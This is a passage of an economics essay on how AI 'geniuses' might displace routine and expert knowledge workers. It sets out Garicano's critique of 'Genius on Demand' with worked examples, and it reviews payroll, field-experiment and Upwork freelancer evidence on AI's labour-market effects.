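Agrawal and colleagues raise this last objection in their conclusion, where they write that treating AI as an independent agent that replaces workers "may not capture the most promising potential of AI technologies". They suggest its value may ultimately come from new ways of working that combine human judgement and understanding of context with AI's computing power. They leave modelling this to future research, but the existing formulas are enough for a first attempt.

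If a tool halves human geniuses' cost parameter from 2 to 1, their lead over an AI working alone doubles, and so does what they add to total value, from 0.041 to 0.081. The highest price they could charge rises from 0.16 to 0.32, and they stay at the frontier.

A tool for routine workers has to be much better to make any difference. If it halves the variance of their guesses, an answer is worth 1 − 2d, and an AI working alone still does better at every distance. Routine workers outperform the AI on some questions only when the tool removes more than five-eighths of the variance. If it removes three-quarters, an answer is worth 1 − d, which beats the AI's 1 − 3d² at every distance beyond 1/3. Routine workers would then do better than the AI on the farthest third of the questions, where the paper's model gives them no work. That location depends heavily on the paper's choice of a straight line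 for one type of worker and a curve for the other, so it shouldn't be taken too seriously. But the calculation does show that complete displacement, which the paper derives for unaided workers, may not hold if they have a good enough tool.

Narayanan (2026), a Princeton computer scientist, is more confident about such partnerships than Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and describes a future of "co-superintelligence" between people and AI. Several of the year's mathematical results, including the elliptic curves of rank 30 and 31 and the stronger Navier–Stokes solution, did come from partnerships.

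The Riemann proof did too, but the AI's role grew as the work went on. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). An AI may therefore start a project as a tool and finish it closer to the model's independent genius.

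## How economists responded, and what labour data show

Economists have written little about *Genius on Demand*. Agrawal and his co-editors call it a "theoretical bedrock" of the NBER volume in their introduction, but this praise is not independent, because Agrawal also co-wrote the paper. The only formal reply is Garicano's comment, which the NBER commissioned. EconPapers, an index of economics research, showed one citation of the working paper in April 2026. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) discuss the paper in one sentence of a long literature review in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*.

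In published notes on the Stanford workshop, the economist Tom Cunningham observed that many of the economists present resisted the hypothetical and that each paper modelled AI differently. In Ben Jones's chapter of the volume, for example, physical experiments and regulatory approval hold back unlimited machine intelligence. In Pascual Restrepo's chapter, wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replicate a person's skills.

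### Garicano's objection: what stays scarce?

Garicano asks what will still be scarce once AI spreads, because prices will change and income will go to whoever owns what is scarce. The comment begins with the more obvious question of why anyone would hire a person if a machine can do the same task for less. Garicano calls this partial-equilibrium reasoning, meaning that it looks at one decision and holds the rest of the economy fixed.

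Garicano takes the answer from a model in Ide and Talamàs's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2025. Problems in the model range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and each is worth 1 when solved. A person or AI with knowledge 0.3 can solve the easiest 30% of them. A person who can't solve a problem can ask a more knowledgeable person or AI, and each request takes up some of the solver's time.

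If AI solves 80% of problems, what a unit of computing power earns depends on how many problems are available and whether AI can work without a person. The table also includes a wage calculation that is not in Garicano's comment, for a worker with knowledge 0.3 who can ask AI for help, with each request using half a unit of computing power.

| | Price of computing power | Price of a problem | The worker earns |
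|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power is scarce | 0.8 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Computing power is abundant, AI works alone | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Computing power is abundant, AI needs a person | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The worker and the AI together solve 80% of problems in every row. The worker asks for help with 70% of all problems, which uses an average of 0.35 units of computing power per problem. When computing power is scarce, that help costs 0.28 and leaves 0.52, more than the 0.3 the worker could produce alone. Garicano says such workers earn a wage for "fuel efficiency", because each problem they solve themselves saves costly computing power.

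When computing power is abundant and AI can work alone, it costs nothing to use AI to help a worker or to replace one. Problems to work on are now scarce, and the owner of one can charge 0.8, which is all the worker and the AI could make from it. Workers who know less than the AI lose their jobs, while those who know more stay on to handle what it cannot solve. Most of the income goes to the owners of problems, who might be firms with customers or data.

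If each problem legally or physically requires a person, human time becomes the bottleneck and all income goes to labour. A worker with knowledge 0.6 would also earn 0.8 in the example, because free AI makes up the difference. Wages bunch together, although people who know more than the AI still earn somewhat more.

### The cost of creating work for AI

Garicano then lets entrepreneurs create new problems at a constant cost C each. C is the cost of "packaging" a messy need as a task that AI can attempt. Packaging includes specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for.

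If C is 0.3 and AI solves 80% of problems, each new task produces a surplus of 0.5. Entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until no computing power is idle, and then bid its price up to 0.5. The worker in the example then earns about 0.33. If C is 0.9, each new task loses 0.1, so nobody creates any. Computing power stays idle, its price is zero, and the worker earns nothing.

A smarter AI can therefore bring work back. If it solves 95% of problems, creating tasks at a cost of C = 0.9 becomes worthwhile again, and computing power is priced at 0.05. But the worker would earn only about 0.03. Garicano proves that wages stay above zero when C is below the value AI produces, but not that people could live on those wages.

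The proof also depends heavily on the constant cost. If entrepreneurs package the easiest needs first, each new task will probably cost more than the last. They would stop once the cost reached 0.8, possibly with plenty of computing power still idle, and the less knowledgeable workers would again have no jobs.

Garicano uses radiology as his example of AI that needs a person. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and a year later AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet demand for radiologists and their wages reached record highs, which Garicano attributes to real-world variation and legal liability that keep a person responsible for each scan. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators,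 but radiologists are still in short supply and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. The article attributes the shortage partly to an ageing population, so although the example shows that AI has not replaced radiologists, it does not show how much of their income depends on the need for a person.

### Where Garicano and the paper disagree

Garicano finds no error in the proofs of *Genius on Demand*. The paper assumes unlimited AI that works alone on a fixed supply of questions, which is the case in the middle row of the table. Garicano also finds that less knowledgeable people lose their work in that case. Garicano adds prices and wages, which the paper leaves out, and an account of where new questions come from.

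Garicano and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb disagree about the conditions under which AI would displace routine workers. The paper's abstract gives one condition, that AI becomes efficient enough. Garicano requires three at once: AI must be autonomous, there must be more computing power than the available problems require, and new problems must be expensive to create. The paper assumes all three but doesn't present them as conditions. A reader who relied only on the abstract would therefore think displacement much more likely than Garicano does.

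Ide and Talamàs's model differs more deeply from *Genius on Demand*, because its workers vary in how much they know rather than in how well they use shared knowledge. Workers who know too little can ask for help, so AI can be useful to the least knowledgeable. Routine workers in *Genius on Demand* never ask for help, because the manager assigns each question to one type of worker.

Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable people lose when autonomous AI has only an ordinary worker's knowledge, because they compete with it for routine work and the best human solvers switch from helping them to supervising AI. When autonomous AI has a solver's knowledge, the least knowledgeable gain because they can get cheap expert help. They gain most from AI that can only advise people, although total output is higher when AI can also work alone. In *Genius on Demand*, by contrast, better AI can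 only take more questions away from routine workers.

The two models also make opposite assumptions about what a manager knows. Ide and Talamàs assume that nobody can easily tell in advance who can solve a problem, so a firm lets cheaper workers try first and gives its experts only the problems those workers can't solve. The manager in *Genius on Demand* knows how far each question is from existing knowledge, so this reason for employing routine workers disappears.

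### The "genius supply shock"

Agrawal and Gans's later essay appeared in December 2025 in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*. They call the arrival of abundant AI geniuses a "genius supply shock" and expect society to adapt to it slowly. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they write that "much of the new problem-solving capacity sits idle" until firms can test what the AI proposes.

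The original model has no limit on testing, but one is easy to add, and it changes the short-run prediction. Suppose firms in the earlier example can test AI's answers to only 10% of all questions. AI is then best used at distances between 0.223 and 0.273, and the human geniuses work just beyond that range, up to 0.373, rather than at the frontier. A quarter of the questions get no answer. Total value is 0.487, compared with 0.614 when AI is unlimited.

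The essay's short-run forecast, in Wladawsky-Berger's summary, is that firms that have not reorganised will use AI on a small set of leading-edge problems, largely substituting for human geniuses and leaving routine workers less affected for a while. In the original model, routine workers are also spared at first, but people handle the leading-edge problems.

In the long run, Agrawal and Gans expect many routine tasks to be reclassified as frontier tasks, because cheaper problem solving makes it worthwhile to attack problems that firms had neglected as too complex or too small. People would then do more supervision and creative exploration. This departs further from the original model, in which the set of questions is fixed. It is close to Garicano's account, in which entrepreneurs also create more work for AI when the cost, including the cost of checking the result, is low enough.

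Catalini and colleagues go further and argue that checking is the main limit on the whole economy. The cost of automating work is falling quickly, they say, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. They don't think using AI to check AI solves the problem, because the two may share blind spots.

### Novices gain, but firms hire fewer of them

Garicano's comment starts from an apparent conflict in the evidence. Payroll data show employment falling among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, while studies inside firms show that AI assistants help the least experienced workers most.

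The payroll evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Catalini and colleagues report its main estimate, a 16% relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was stable or growing where AI mostly assists people. According to the summary in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), more experienced workers in exposed occupations kept their jobs, and wages changed little.

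In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, a talk given six weeks after the comment, Garicano (2025) lists evidence on both sides. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that junior employment at firms adopting AI fell mainly because the firms hired more slowly, not because they dismissed people. On the other side, a study of 5,179 customer support agents found the largest gains among the least skilled. Consultants who performed below the median improved by 43% with GPT-4. In field experiments with 4,867 software developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

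These results are compatible because an experiment inside a firm measures AI's effect on people who already have the job, while payroll data also reflect people who were never hired. A support agent can become more productive with AI while the firm needs fewer new agents. Garicano explains both results by distinguishing the conditions under which AI assists workers from those under which it displaces them.

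Slower hiring also suggests how the model's short run might end. Contracts and adjustment costs keep routine workers in their jobs but do much less for applicants. A firm that wanted to give routine work to AI would probably start by leaving vacancies unfilled, which would affect the youngest workers first.

That would do harm that the model cannot capture. In its medical example, residents are the routine workers and specialists are the geniuses, but specialists were once residents. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training ground the "missing junior loop". If it halved the number of human geniuses in the long-run example, from enough for 20% of the questions to enough for 10%, total value would fall only from 0.791 to 0.773, because AI would answer the rest almost as well. The fall would be far larger if Catalini and colleagues are right that people must check the AI's work.

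Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, describes a similar split within one organisation. The economist Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, with a staff of about 35, and believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did then. He sees deciding what the council should do next as a separate and more important question. The essay is a thought experiment with almost no data, but Furman knew the work in detail.

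In a chapter of the NBER volume, Manning and Aguirre count 7.2 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Agrawal and his co-editors write that this "validates concerns" about routine knowledge workers. The count is useful for identifying who would suffer if displacement came, but it doesn't show whether anyone has lost work, because exposure is only an estimate of what AI could do.

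### Freelancers: price matters more, skill matters less

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, the most detailed of the 2026 studies, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each line of work by the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They compared how demand changed for work with higher and lower scores after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

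The number of contracts fell by about 7% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, and by 9.6% in the final year of the data. To learn what clients were looking for, Siddiq and Zhang also trained a statistical model to predict each freelancer's contracts from their profile, credentials, reputation and hourly rate, and measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction.

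| Change in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work | Whole period after ChatGPT | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Importance of skills, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Importance of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles over weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of expensive freelancers over cheap ones | −3.2% | −7.9% |

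Part of this pattern is mechanical, because the contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so some had to fall when demand fell. The rise in the importance of price is more informative because it happened while demand was falling. Clients also moved toward cheaper freelancers, although that shift is statistically clear only in the final year. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is making labour more of a commodity, because clients who expect similar work from everyone have less reason to pay for a better profile.

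The study misses freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, so it may understate the damage. It takes skills and hourly rates from profiles as they stood in that month, not when clients made their choices. Its measure of a strong profile is also closely correlated with earlier demand, at 0.71, so the shrinking lead may partly reflect how busy freelancers already were rather than how strong their profiles were.

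INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that Hui, Reshef and Zhou had already found the steepest falls in work and pay among high-earning freelancers. This is nearly the reverse of the payroll data, where the harm fell on beginners rather than experienced workers. The type of work may explain the difference. A freelance contract is often for a single deliverable, which a client can give to a cheaper person with AI or do without hiring anyone, while a senior employee's job, like a radiologist's, combines many tasks.

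Among Garicano's cases, the Upwork results look most like AI that still needs a person, because knowledge earns a smaller premium. There was also some displacement, since the total number of contracts fell. In *Genius on Demand*, the price of human genius also falls once AI can do most of the same work. But a good Upwork profile is weak evidence of genius in the paper's sense.

### Why the data do not test the model

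None of these studies measures how far a question lies from existing knowledge, the one variable that every prediction in *Genius on Demand* depends on. Exposure scores measure whether AI could speed up a task, which does not show whether the task is new or familiar. Age, pay and reputation are equally poor ways to tell routine workers from geniuses.

The AI in the data also differs from the AI in the model. For most of the period its abilities were limited, and people mainly used it as a tool. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found that fewer than half had adopted generative AI within most occupations and tasks. Stable employment among experienced workers and falling employment among the young therefore cannot refute or confirm a prediction about unlimited AI geniuses.

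A direct test would need records of individual questions. For example, a hospital could rate how unusual each scan is and track who reads it, before and after it lets AI read scans alone. The model predicts that specialists would move to the most unusual scans as soon as the AI arrived, and residents would lose the ordinary ones later, once the hospital could reassign them.
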